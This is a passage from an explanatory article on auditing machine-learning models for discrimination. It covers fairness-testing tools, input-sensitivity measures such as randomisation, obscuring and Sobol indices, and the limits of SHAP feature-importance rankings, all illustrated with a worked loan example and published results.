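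Their own method, LIMI, starts with a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that turns lists of random numbers into artificial records resembling real ones. LIMI generates a million records and gets the model's decision on each. It then fits a flat boundary, $w \cdot z + b = 0$, between the lists of numbers $z$ that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. One calculation moves any list onto that boundary:

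$$z_0 = z - \frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The model's true boundary is unlikely to be flat, so LIMI also tries a point slightly to each side of $z_0$. It turns these points back into records and checks whether any belongs to a discriminatory pair. Each attempt takes only a few calculations, so LIMI is fast as well as more realistic.

Xiao and colleagues ran LIMI and six earlier methods for up to an hour each. The table shows the results for a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The realism score compares the generated data with the real data, by single columns and by pairs of columns. A perfect match scores 100%.

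| Method | Access needed | Failing inputs found | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Black-box | 3,484 | 51% |
| Symbolic method | Black-box | 1,806 | 43% |
| ADF | White-box | 11,540 | 64% |
| EIDIG | White-box | 12,503 | 63% |
| NeuronFair | White-box | 12,791 | 64% |
| ExpGA | Black-box | 40,877 | 41% |
| LIMI | Black-box | 86,065 | 81% |

The realism score describes the generated data as a whole, so it doesn't mean that 81% of LIMI's inputs describe possible people. A set with a high score could still include impossible ones, such as 10-year-old borrowers. LIMI also needs data similar to the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have even if they can query the model freely.

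### What the number of failures means

The 86,065 failing inputs are not a count of victims, and the number depends heavily on where the program looked. Agarwal and colleagues' results for another census income model show this dependence. With sex as the protected attribute, 1 of Themis's 990 random inputs failed (0.1%). Of the 77 records that the symbolic method took from the training data, 12 failed (16%). Of the 923 inputs that it then created near earlier failures, 450 failed (49%).

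Counts from different studies are not comparable. With sex as the protected attribute, ExpGA found 141,049 failing inputs in an hour in Fan and colleagues' census model, but only 40,877 in Xiao and colleagues' model. The two groups used different networks and computers. A count can help a researcher choose between methods tested under the same conditions, but it is little help in judging which of two companies has the fairer model.

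An auditor who wants to know how many people a model affects can run the same check on real records. When Xiao and colleagues did this for race, 16.3% of the census records failed, compared with 7.1% of random inputs, so random testing would have understated the failure rate among the people in the data by more than half. The rate for real records still does not show which race the model favours, if any, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

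Developers also use failing inputs to repair models. When Xiao and colleagues retrained the census model with some of LIMI's inputs, the share of real records that failed the test for race fell from 16.3% to 8.6%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The selection-rate gap narrowed only from 9 points to 8. This is unsurprising because the retraining targeted the model's direct use of race, and much of a gap between groups can come from other inputs.

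### Finding the worst failures

A developer cannot examine thousands of failures, and counting them does not distinguish tiny changes in score from huge ones. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how severe the discrimination is. Its program, HyFair, tries different combinations of a person's protected attributes, keeps their other inputs fixed, and sorts the model's scores into bands five percentage points wide. This measure, $k$, is the number of bands that contain a score.

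HyFair uses a solver to find a first failing input, then searches randomly for inputs with a higher $k$. On one census model, it found an average of 2,245 failing inputs per run, but only about four reached the highest $k$, 19. For those few, changing the protected attributes alone could move the score across almost its whole range, so they are a good place for a developer to start.

However, an attribute with only two values can never produce a $k$ above 2. If a model used only sex, recorded as male or female, $k$ would be 2 whether the scores differed by 10 points or 90. A high $k$ is therefore a better guide to discrimination by age, or by several attributes together, than to discrimination by sex alone.

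### Inputs that depend on the protected attribute

The searches described so far change the protected attribute and leave the person's other inputs alone. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that this ignores any relationship between the protected attribute and the other inputs. In the census data, for example, changing a married man's sex produces a woman whose recorded relationship is "husband". A model may react to that odd combination rather than to her sex.

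Proxies are a bigger problem. None of these programs would find a pair in the loan model from the first section, because that model never receives the applicant's group. If the tester treats postcode as the protected attribute instead, changing it changes the decision for every high earner, or half of all applicants.

But treating income as the protected attribute also produces failures for half of all applicants, everyone in postcode A. The search gives the tester no reason to suspect postcode more than income. To see the difference, the tester must already know that 80% of group 1 and only 20% of group 2 live in postcode A, while the two groups earn the same.

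Du and Chen use relationships of this kind to guide the search. Their program, CausalFT, estimates from the training data which inputs influence which others, then picks the unprotected input that the protected attribute affects most strongly and directly. In data about law students, with race as the protected attribute, that input was the law school admission test score. The program starts with pairs that may differ in both race and test score, and holds these two inputs fixed while it varies the others.

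Du and Chen added CausalFT to six existing methods, including the symbolic method, ADF, EIDIG and ExpGA. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, model, method and measure. To keep the tests realistic, CausalFT uses only values that occur in the training data and tries to match each generated input with a real record. The pairs it reports must still differ only in the protected attribute, so it can find more cases of direct discrimination but would find nothing in the loan model.

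*Fairness Invariants* also changes the dependent inputs. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate their program, Remi, on a simulated hiring system that uses only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college (lower is better), not ethnicity. In the simulation, belonging to one ethnic group worsens the college rank by five places.

The system hires anyone whose college ranks fifth or better, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. An applicant from outside the disadvantaged group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3, so the system hires them. If they had belonged to the disadvantaged group, their college would have ranked 21st and their score would have been −8, so the system would have rejected them. Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 would have got a different decision if their ethnicity, and with it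 their college rank, had been different, but a search that changed only ethnicity would have found none of them.

The researchers knew exactly how to adjust the college rank because the simulation specified the effect of ethnicity. This is rarely possible with real data. In the loan example, even if group membership fully explained the difference in where people live, the tester would not know which individuals would have lived elsewhere had they belonged to the other group. At one extreme, everyone in group 2 who lives in postcode A would still live there if they belonged to group 1, and the decision would change for 60% of high earners. At the other extreme, everyone's postcode would change, either to A or from A, and the decision would change for all high earners. The data are consistent with both extremes and everything in between.

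Remi also looks for patterns in the failures it finds. It trains a decision tree to separate applicants whose decision changes from those whose decision stays the same. The tree's branches become rules about where the system breaks the "invariant", the requirement that both versions of a person get the same decision. A developer can learn much more from these rules than from a list of affected applicants. For the hiring system, 97 rules covered 98% of the failures. One rule, which covered 301 failures, describes applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience whose colleges rank between about 15th and 17th.

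The researchers then stopped the system from automatically deciding the cases of applicants who matched the rules, which cut the number of failures from 2,250 to 2. In neural networks, the same approach cut failures by 40% to 70%. These figures don't cover what happens to the people whose decisions the system withholds. If a human reviewer decides their cases instead, the result will be fairer only if the reviewer treats both groups equally.

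### Testing and proof

A search that finds no discriminatory pairs does not prove that none exist, however long it runs. Huang and colleagues used concolic testing, which combines a run on a concrete input with symbolic reasoning about the other paths the program could have taken. Starting from real records, their tool found discriminatory pairs in 23 of 25 neural networks, including four in which random sampling had found none. The tool found no pair in one credit model after trying 1,500 records, but Fairify, an earlier program, did find one.

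Retraining does not always remove all discrimination. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of a census model that had been retrained with inputs from ADF or EIDIG. Retraining had reduced the share of sampled inputs that failed from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but each version still had at least one discriminatory pair.

Formal verification aims to prove that no discriminatory pair exists. PyFair, which Huang and colleagues built to do this, combines two copies of the model into one network. The copies receive the same unprotected inputs but different protected attributes, and the network outputs 1 if their decisions differ. A discriminatory pair exists exactly when some valid input makes the output 1, so PyFair checks whether such an input exists.

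Many of these networks consist of neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once the program fixes which neurons are passing numbers on, the calculation up to the final decision becomes linear, and a solver can check it exactly. But $m$ such neurons have up to $2^m$ on-off patterns, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 neurons, and the combined network has twice as many neurons as the original. Many patterns are impossible, but the rest can still be too many to check.

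To test PyFair, the researchers built five small models that could not discriminate by age because they had set the weight on age to zero. PyFair proved this for only two of the models within the 30-minute limit. One proof took 40 seconds, and the other finished two seconds before the limit. The results for the other three models were inconclusive.

A proof also holds only for what the tester gave to the solver. If the tester leaves out some valid inputs, the model may discriminate on those inputs. The proof may also apply to an idealised version of the model that ignores how computers round numbers.

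Some certificates may be wrong. HyFair certifies a model as fair if the largest possible difference between the scores of the two copies is no more than five percentage points. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two models trained on bank marketing data, but in the same comparison Fairify found discriminatory pairs in both. Huang and colleagues also found such pairs in both models. HyFair's tolerance for small differences does not explain this, because the failures Fairify found in one of the models spread the scores over about five bands. HyFair's solver may have reached its 100-second limit, or the programs may have allowed different inputs. An auditor should search separately for counterexamples before relying on a certificate.

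Even a correct proof covers only the definition of fairness that the tester chose, so a verifier could certify the loan model immediately despite the 30-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

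## Measuring how much a model depends on each input

The searches in the last section look for individual discriminatory pairs. Input sensitivity analysis instead changes an input for a whole population, so an auditor can compare inputs and find out which produces a gap.

A model depends directly on group membership if changing only the recorded group changes some of its decisions. It depends indirectly if it uses other inputs that contain information about the group. The loan model from the first section depends on the group only indirectly, through the postcode. Some methods measure only one kind of dependence, so a result of zero can be correct even when the other kind causes a large gap.

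### Replacing an input with random draws

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a method that needs only black-box access and a representative set of records. The auditor first chooses a quantity of interest, $Q$, such as the approval rate for women or the selection-rate gap. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the real records and calculate $Q$.
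2. In every record, replace one input with a value drawn at random from the whole population, and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the model again and recalculate $Q$.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

The influence of input $i$ is the difference between the two values of $Q$:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X$ stands for the real records and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same records with input $i$ replaced by the random draw $U_i$.

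The random draw breaks any link between that input and the rest of the person's record. Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company that hires few women. If randomising the applicants' recorded sex doesn't change the share of women hired, but randomising their ability to lift weights raises it, the company is selecting on strength rather than sex.

In the loan example, half the applicants live in postcode A and half are high earners. The table shows what happens when an auditor randomises each input. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match whether the applicant would repay.

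| Randomised | Decisions changed | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30 points | 75% |
| Postcode | 25% | 0 points | 75% |
| Income | 25% | 30 points | 50% |
| Recorded group | 0% | 30 points | 75% |

Swapping every applicant's postcode would change 50% of decisions, as the last section showed. Drawing each postcode at random changes only 25%, because half of the draws return the postcode the applicant already had. Income and postcode affect decisions equally, but only postcode affects the gap. An auditor who wants to explain a gap should therefore use the gap as the quantity of interest.

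Datta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One was the US census income data from the last section. The other was a survey of Americans born from 1980 to 1984, with a model that predicts whether someone has ever been arrested. They trained each model with and without sex as an input. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple type of model:

| | Census data | Arrest data |
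|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by randomising sex, with sex as an input | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| Predictions changed by randomising sex, without sex as an input | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation between sex and prediction, with sex as an input | 0.218 | 0.265 |
| Correlation between sex and prediction, without sex as an input | 0.215 | 0.253 |

Removing sex from the inputs eliminated the direct dependence, but the predictions were almost as closely related to sex as before. An auditor has to randomise the other inputs to find out why. In a census model that did receive sex, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for randomising sex itself.

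An input that correlates with a protected attribute can also reduce the gap between groups' predictions. Randomising people's history of drug use widened the racial gap in arrest predictions by about 8 points. An auditor who recommended deleting that input because it correlates with race could have made the disparity worse.

### Removing what the other inputs reveal

Randomising each input can identify a proxy, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of everything the other inputs reveal about a group. To measure this, *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses a method called obscuring, which changes all the other inputs just enough that none of them alone reveals the group.

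For a numerical input, the method compares people who have the same rank within their own group. Suppose the 90th percentile of income is $60,000 in group 1 and $50,000 in group 2. Everyone at that percentile gets the median of the two figures, $55,000. In general, the new value at percentile $u$ is

$$F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_{a}\, F_a^{-1}(u),$$

where $F_a^{-1}(u)$ is the value at that percentile in group $a$. Both groups then have the same distribution of incomes, but people keep their rank within their group, so the input retains much of its other information. For a categorical input such as postcode, the method moves as few people as possible between categories until the proportions match.

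The auditor runs the existing model on the obscured data, without retraining it. The indirect influence of attribute $i$ is the loss of accuracy:

$$II(i) = \text{acc}(X, Y, f) - \text{acc}(X_{\setminus i}, Y, f),$$

where $X_{\setminus i}$ is the data after obscuring. Despite its name, this measure also includes direct influence, because the procedure removes the attribute itself if the model uses it.

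In the loan example, the method would move 30% of group 1 out of postcode A and 30% of group 2 into it, so that half of each group lived there. If the choice of whom to move is unrelated to income, half of those moved are high earners, so 15% of all decisions change. Both groups' approval rates become 25%, but accuracy stays at 75% because as many creditworthy applicants gain a loan as lose one. The formula therefore gives an indirect influence of zero, even though the influence of group membership on the decisions explains the entire gap in approval rates.

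A second measure, consistency, avoids this problem by comparing the new decisions with the model's original ones. It falls from 100% to 85% in the loan example. Adler and colleagues introduced it because accuracy gave noisy rankings on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, where the models performed poorly. The cancellation is another good reason to prefer consistency for fairness audits.

Adler and colleagues first checked the method on 6,000 artificial records. Inputs B and C were exact multiples of input A, and a decision tree trained on the data used only A. The table compares obscuring with an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which shuffles an input's values among the records.

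| Input | Predictions changed by shuffling | Predictions changed by obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 47% |
| C | 0% | 47% |
| Random number | 0% | 4% |
| Constant | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling correctly showed that the model used only A, and obscuring correctly showed that B and C carried the same information.

The two methods also gave different results for a decision tree trained on the census data. Shuffling sex or race changed almost no predictions, while obscuring sex changed 13% and obscuring race changed 8%. But these percentages probably don't measure indirect dependence alone. Obscuring the census weight, which is the number of people a record represents, changed 17% of predictions. The weight should have little to do with a person's income, so some of the changes may come from disturbing so many inputs at once. The 4% for the random number also suggests this. An auditor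 should run the method on an irrelevant input before interpreting the result for sex or race.

The rankings were more stable on the records of 38,624 prisoners released in 1994. Three types of model predicted rearrest within three years, and in all of them the most influential inputs were earlier arrests, age at release and time served. Sex was among the four least influential.

### Dividing up the variance

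Engineers have long used Sobol indices to find out which inputs matter most in a simulation. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply them to fairness. The basic index for an input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)\big)}.$$

To calculate the index, the auditor finds the average output for each value of the input, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the outputs. If the input is the protected attribute, the index is zero when every group has the same average output, which for approve-or-refuse decisions is demographic parity.

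The loan decision has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The approval rate is 50% in postcode A and zero elsewhere, and the variance of these two rates is 0.0625. Dividing 0.0625 by 0.1875 gives postcode an index of one third. Income has the same index. The remaining third is an interaction, because an applicant needs both a high income and the right postcode. Each input's total index is its own third plus the interaction, or two thirds.

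The approval rates of the two groups, 40% and 10%, have a variance of 0.0225, so the index for group membership is 0.12. This 12% of the variance overlaps with the postcode's share rather than adding to it, since the group affects decisions only through the postcode.

When inputs are correlated, the ordinary index includes indirect dependence. To separate it out, Bénesse and colleagues use additional indices that exclude correlations. One of them holds all the other inputs fixed and measures the variation that remains:

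$$T_i^{\text{ind}} = \frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)\big)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for every input except $i$. For the loan applicants' group, this independent index is zero.

The researchers showed the difference with two artificial variables, $S$ and $X$, that had a correlation of 0.5. When the output depended only on $X$, the protected attribute $S$ had an ordinary index of 0.25 and an independent index of zero. When the output was $0.7X + 0.3S$, its indices were 0.53 and 0.09. Even when the output depended directly on $S$, most of the association between them came from the correlation of $S$ with $X$.

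For real data, Bénesse and colleagues used related indices that compare whole distributions instead of variances. In the census data, sex influenced predictions largely through other inputs. For the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants, race had an independent index of zero, and they concluded that the algorithm made virtually no use of it. That is weak evidence, because every other variable, including the number of earlier offences, also had an independent index of zero.

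The results for group membership in the loan example show which kind of dependence each method measures.

| Measurement | Result for group | Dependence measured |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by randomising the recorded group | 0% | Direct |
| Decisions changed by obscuring the group | 15% | Direct and indirect |
| Ordinary Sobol index | 0.12 | Direct and indirect |
| Independent Sobol index | 0 | Direct |

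A low Sobol index can be misleading when a group is small. Let $p$ be the group's share of applicants, $\Delta$ the selection-rate gap and $s$ the overall approval rate. For two groups, the ordinary index is

$$S = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{s(1-s)}.$$

If group 2 made up only 5% of loan applicants and each group's approval rate stayed the same, the index would fall from 0.12 to about 0.02, but the impact ratio would still be 0.25. The index also doesn't show which group the model favours.

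The number of model runs required can be another obstacle. According to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023), a standard method needs $(p+1)n$ runs to estimate the basic indices, where $p$ is now the number of inputs and $n$ the sample size. Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 inputs, so a sample of 1,000 would require 16,000 runs. This is easy for a developer but may be difficult for an outsider if the company allows them only a few queries.

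### Measuring the capacity to act as a proxy

An auditor may want to screen inputs before anyone trains a model. The usual way is to measure the correlation between each input and the protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that an average measure can miss an input that reveals the group for only a few people. Sharma instead looks for the most revealing value, or range of values, and flags the input if

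$$\max_R P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T,$$

where $Z=1$ means that a person belongs to the group and $R$ is a range of the input $X$. For a numerical input, the auditor could use ten ranges with equal numbers of people.

A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes inconsistently. To reach 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group were half the population, but about 614 times as common if it were 3%. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, $B$, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

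$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

In a test on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of the people were in the group. The table shows the results for three inputs that Sharma had made into strong proxies. Mutual information measures how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about whether a person is in the group, averaged over everyone.

| Type of proxy | Highest group share | Correlation | Mutual information |
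|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises smoothly with the input | 95% | 0.65 | 0.315 |
| Group concentrated in one range | 91% | 0.02 | 0.147 |
| Revealing value that only 1% of people have | 92% | 0.19 | 0.014 |

Correlation barely detected the second proxy, and mutual information was very low for the third. The census data had a similar problem. Being from the United States had higher mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race than being from China, India or Vietnam did, because so many more people are from the United States.

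The test's result depends heavily on the choice of $B$. In the loan example, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in postcode A, a ratio of 4. The test would flag postcode with $B=3$ but not with $B=19$, the value in Sharma's artificial test, even though postcode causes the whole gap. On Californian census data, Sharma used $B=3$ and flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race". That group made up about 12% of the population and 29% of people without a high-school diploma, so most people without a diploma belonged to other groups.

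Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The test measures what an input could reveal, not whether a model uses it. It also checks one input at a time, so it can miss weak proxies that together reveal a person's group. An auditor can look for such combinations by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. When Adler and colleagues did this with the census data, the predictions scored about 0.62 for sex and 0.24 for race, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

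### Inputs that work together

Changing one input at a time can miss a model's dependence on several inputs together. Suppose a lender has three inputs that each record the applicant's postcode, and its model uses whichever postcode most of them give. Randomising any one input changes nothing, because the other two still agree, but randomising all three together closes the gap. In the census data, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence on the prediction.

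They therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs, replacing the whole set with values from another randomly chosen person. They average each input's added effect over many sets to give it a single number, the Shapley value, which SHAP also uses. A total Sobol index also includes joint effects, but *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that this index does not show which inputs interact.

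Obscuring and Sharma's test can also fail when two inputs reveal a person's group only in combination. Suppose everyone in group 1 gives the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, everyone in group 2 says yes to one and no to the other, and half of each group says yes to each question. Neither answer alone reveals a person's group, so Sharma's test passes both questions, and obscuring leaves both unchanged. Yet a model that approves people whose two answers match would approve all of group 1 and none of group 2. Randomising the answers to either question would expose the problem, because the gap in approval rates would disappear.

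### Combinations that cannot occur

Randomising inputs can also create impossible records, such as the female "husbands" in the census data from the last section. Randomising relationship widened the gap between men and women by about 9 points, and part of that increase may come from how the model handles such records. Taking both marital status and relationship from the same other person would keep the two consistent, but they could still conflict with the sex or age in the original record.

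Measuring this dependence is harder for language models, because their input is text with no separate field for race or sex. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) change the model's internal representation instead. They find a direction in that representation that corresponds to an attribute such as sex, set each input to a neutral point along it, and measure how the output changes as they move along that direction.

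In Llama 3.1's credit decisions, changing the applicant's stated sex produced a gap of less than 1 percentage point, while the internal change produced a gap of 5 points. In an invented criminal trial, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African-American English about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream English, but the internal measure of racial sensitivity was about 20 points.

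The larger figures may reveal associations that the text changes missed. When Cyberey and colleagues used text with stronger implicit signals of sex, the gaps moved towards the internal estimates. But the result for Saul-7B fell from 20 points to 5 when they derived the racial direction from a different dataset. They suggest that it fell because the two directions came from different layers of the model and had different scales. Changing a model's internal numbers may also put it in a state that no real text would produce, so an auditor should not treat the 20 points as a forecast of how often race would change a verdict.

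### When the influence may be justified

An influential proxy may also be a good predictor. For example, lifting ability is relevant to work at a moving company even though men are stronger on average. Sharma notes that lenders generally accept credit scores despite differences in scores between demographic groups. Datta and colleagues don't treat a high influence score as proof of discrimination.

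An auditor can measure an input's effect on accuracy as well as on the gap to help judge whether its influence is justified. In the loan example, randomising income reduces accuracy from 75% to 50% and leaves the gap unchanged. Randomising postcode closes the gap without reducing accuracy, so the lender would struggle to defend using it.

Randomising an input can still make it look more useful than it is, because the existing model was trained with that input. In the first section's example, approving all high earners would remove both the errors and the gap. Before accepting that a proxy is necessary, an auditor should therefore ask the developer to train a model without it and compare that model with the existing one. The selective labels problem makes this comparison difficult for real lenders.

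## What feature-importance rankings can and cannot show

Randomising an input shows how much the decisions about a whole population depend on it. Feature-importance scores can also explain the decision about one person, and averaging these scores over many people ranks the inputs. A low rank for race or sex does not by itself show that the model is fair.

### How SHAP divides up a decision

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. The score of input $i$ is

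$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ keep this person's values and the others take values from other people. The bracket is therefore the change in the average when input $i$ also takes this person's value. The inputs can join in any order, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

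In the loan example, an approved applicant must be a high earner in postcode A. With neither input fixed, the average approval rate is 0.25. Fixing income at this applicant's level raises the rate to 0.50, because half of all applicants live in postcode A, and then fixing postcode raises it to 1. Income therefore adds 0.25 and postcode adds 0.50. These contributions swap if postcode is fixed first, so each input's average score is 0.375. Together the two scores account for the 0.75 difference between this applicant's outcome and the average. Fixing the applicant's group never changes the approval rate, so group scores 0.

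The same calculation gives these scores for the four types of applicant, each of which makes up a quarter of the total:

| Applicant | Decision | Income | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earner in postcode A | Approved | +0.375 | +0.375 | 0 |
| High earner elsewhere | Refused | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Lower earner in postcode A | Refused | −0.375 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Lower earner elsewhere | Refused | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

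A ranking usually averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, so income and postcode tie at 0.25 and the group comes last with 0. The ranking correctly shows what the model uses, but it does not show the 30-point gap in approval rates or that postcode causes all of it.

The scores also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the auditor compares the same approved applicant only with members of group 1, most of whom live in postcode A, income scores 0.45 and postcode 0.15. If the comparison is with members of group 2, income scores 0.30 and postcode 0.60, which reverses their ranking even though the applicant and the model are the same. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that real SHAP scores are also sensitive to this choice.

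The conditional version of SHAP draws the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already fixed. This avoids impossible combinations, but a feature can then receive a score just because it is correlated with something the model uses. For an approved applicant in group 1, the conditional version gives income a score of 0.40, postcode 0.25 and group membership 0.10, even though the model never receives group membership as an input. An auditor who reads a score for race therefore needs to know which version of SHAP produced it.

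### When race or sex has a low score

In real data, too, predictions can differ widely between groups even when the feature that defines those groups has a low importance score. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on US census income data and ranked its inputs by SHAP. Education scored 0.891, age 0.690 and race only 0.010. Yet the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. They suggest that race influences the predictions through correlated inputs.

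The ratio is imprecise because it comes from 500 test cases and a crude grouping of five racial categories into two. The network is also a stand-in that the paper's software trains, so the figures do not describe any company's model. But whatever its exact value, the ratio measures a difference in outcomes, while the score measures direct dependence on the race column.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, compared two models trained on the same census data. The first used sex as an input, and the second no longer depended on it directly. In the second model, the importance score for sex fell to zero, while the scores for marital status and relationship rose. The two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women barely changed, from 0.193 to 0.184. Anyone who looked only at the score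 for sex would have wrongly concluded that the second model had removed the gap.

A low average can even hide direct dependence if it affects a small group. Suppose a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, and belonging to a group that makes up 1% of the population lowers a person's log-odds of approval by 0.5. That would cut an even chance of approval to 38%. If a share $p$ of people belong to the group and the effect has size $\beta$, the average SHAP score is

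$$2\beta p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.010.$$

This happens to match the score for race in the census network. The match doesn't show that the network treats a small racial group this way, but the average score cannot rule it out.

A model's owner can also make importance scores misleading, so a low score for a protected attribute does not prove that the model is fair.

### Attributing the gap itself

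Begley and colleagues propose explaining the gap instead of the individual predictions. In effect, their method averages each input's SHAP scores within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\Phi_i = E[\phi_i \mid A=1] - E[\phi_i \mid A=2].$$

These differences add up to the gap between the groups' average outputs. In the loan example, postcode has an average score of +0.15 in group 1 and −0.15 in group 2, while income averages 0 in both. Income and postcode tied in the ordinary ranking, but postcode accounts for all 30 points of the gap, and income and group membership account for none.

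The total gives some protection against a misleading score for a single input. In the second census model, sex contributed zero, but the contributions still had to add up to 0.184. Begley and colleagues also calculate each input's contribution to accuracy, which helps an auditor judge whether the input's role is legitimate. In their original model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input, but it also contributed heavily to the gap.

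*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) calculates each input's contribution to each group's outcomes separately before subtracting one group's figure from the other's. The separate figures show how narrowing the gap would affect each group. If income raises the approval rates of both men and women, but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap by approving more women. The paper also provides a statistical test of whether an input's contribution differs between the groups.

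The two methods give conflicting results for the census data. Begley and colleagues found that marital status widened the gap in men's favour. Under most of the scoring formulas that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried, marital status worked against men, while age and weekly hours worked against women. One possible reason is that Begley and colleagues fill in missing inputs with other people's values, whereas Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe dropping them. An auditor who reports the direction of a contribution should check that another method gives the same direction.

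An auditor also has to choose whether to explain the model's score or the final decision. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that comparing groups' SHAP scores one input at a time can miss a difference in the model's outputs. Its counterexample works for the two yes-or-no questions from the last section, where each person in group 1 gives the same answer to both questions and each person in group 2 gives different answers. An imaginary lender scores applicants 1 if they say yes only to the first question, −1 if they say yes only to the second, and 0 otherwise.

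Half of each group says yes to each question, so a question's SHAP values are +0.5 for half of each group and −0.5 for the other half, and the groups look identical on these values. But everyone in group 1 scores 0, while people in group 2 score 1 or −1. If the lender approves only applicants who score 1, it approves half of group 2 and nobody in group 1.

Attributing the gap in decisions instead of the gap in scores reveals the problem, and each question accounts for 25 of the 50 points. Those 25 points are a share of the gap under Shapley's rule and do not predict how far the gap would shrink without that question. Randomising the answers to either question would close the whole gap, because the lender needs both answers to tell the groups apart.

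*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) compares whole explanations by training a second model to guess each person's protected attribute from all of that person's SHAP scores. If it guesses better than chance, the first model's decisions rest on different reasons in different groups. Ferrara, a co-author, argues that this test can reveal unequal treatment even when outcome rates are equal. In the earlier hiring example, the career-break scores would count against women and the certificate scores in their favour, although the interview rates match.

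The test is very strict, however. It would also flag a moving company's model that selects on lifting ability, since men and women would score differently on that input. The company would then have to show that the job requires that strength.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

People also use importance scores to answer questions about changes to an input. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would have helped, and an auditor may ask whether a small difference in age affects the decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and similar methods cannot guarantee better answers than guessing. Their proof has three premises:

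1. The method is complete and linear. "Complete" means that a person's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. "Linear" means that when a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties.
2. The input can vary over a range around the person's own value, and some of the people used for comparison have values outside the range the question is about.
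3. The possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Given these premises, a model can combine any behaviour inside the range with any score. Suppose two models use income as their only input. Both predict a 0.6 chance of repayment for an applicant who earns $50,000, and both have an average prediction of 0.4. Completeness then fixes the applicant's score for income at 0.2 in both models. Between incomes of $45,000 and $55,000, however, the prediction could rise in one model and fall in the other. Both can still average 0.4 because their predictions for other incomes can make up the difference. The applicant gets the same score from both models, so cannot tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

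Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Taking the worst case over all the possible models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no test based on the score can guarantee a better combination.

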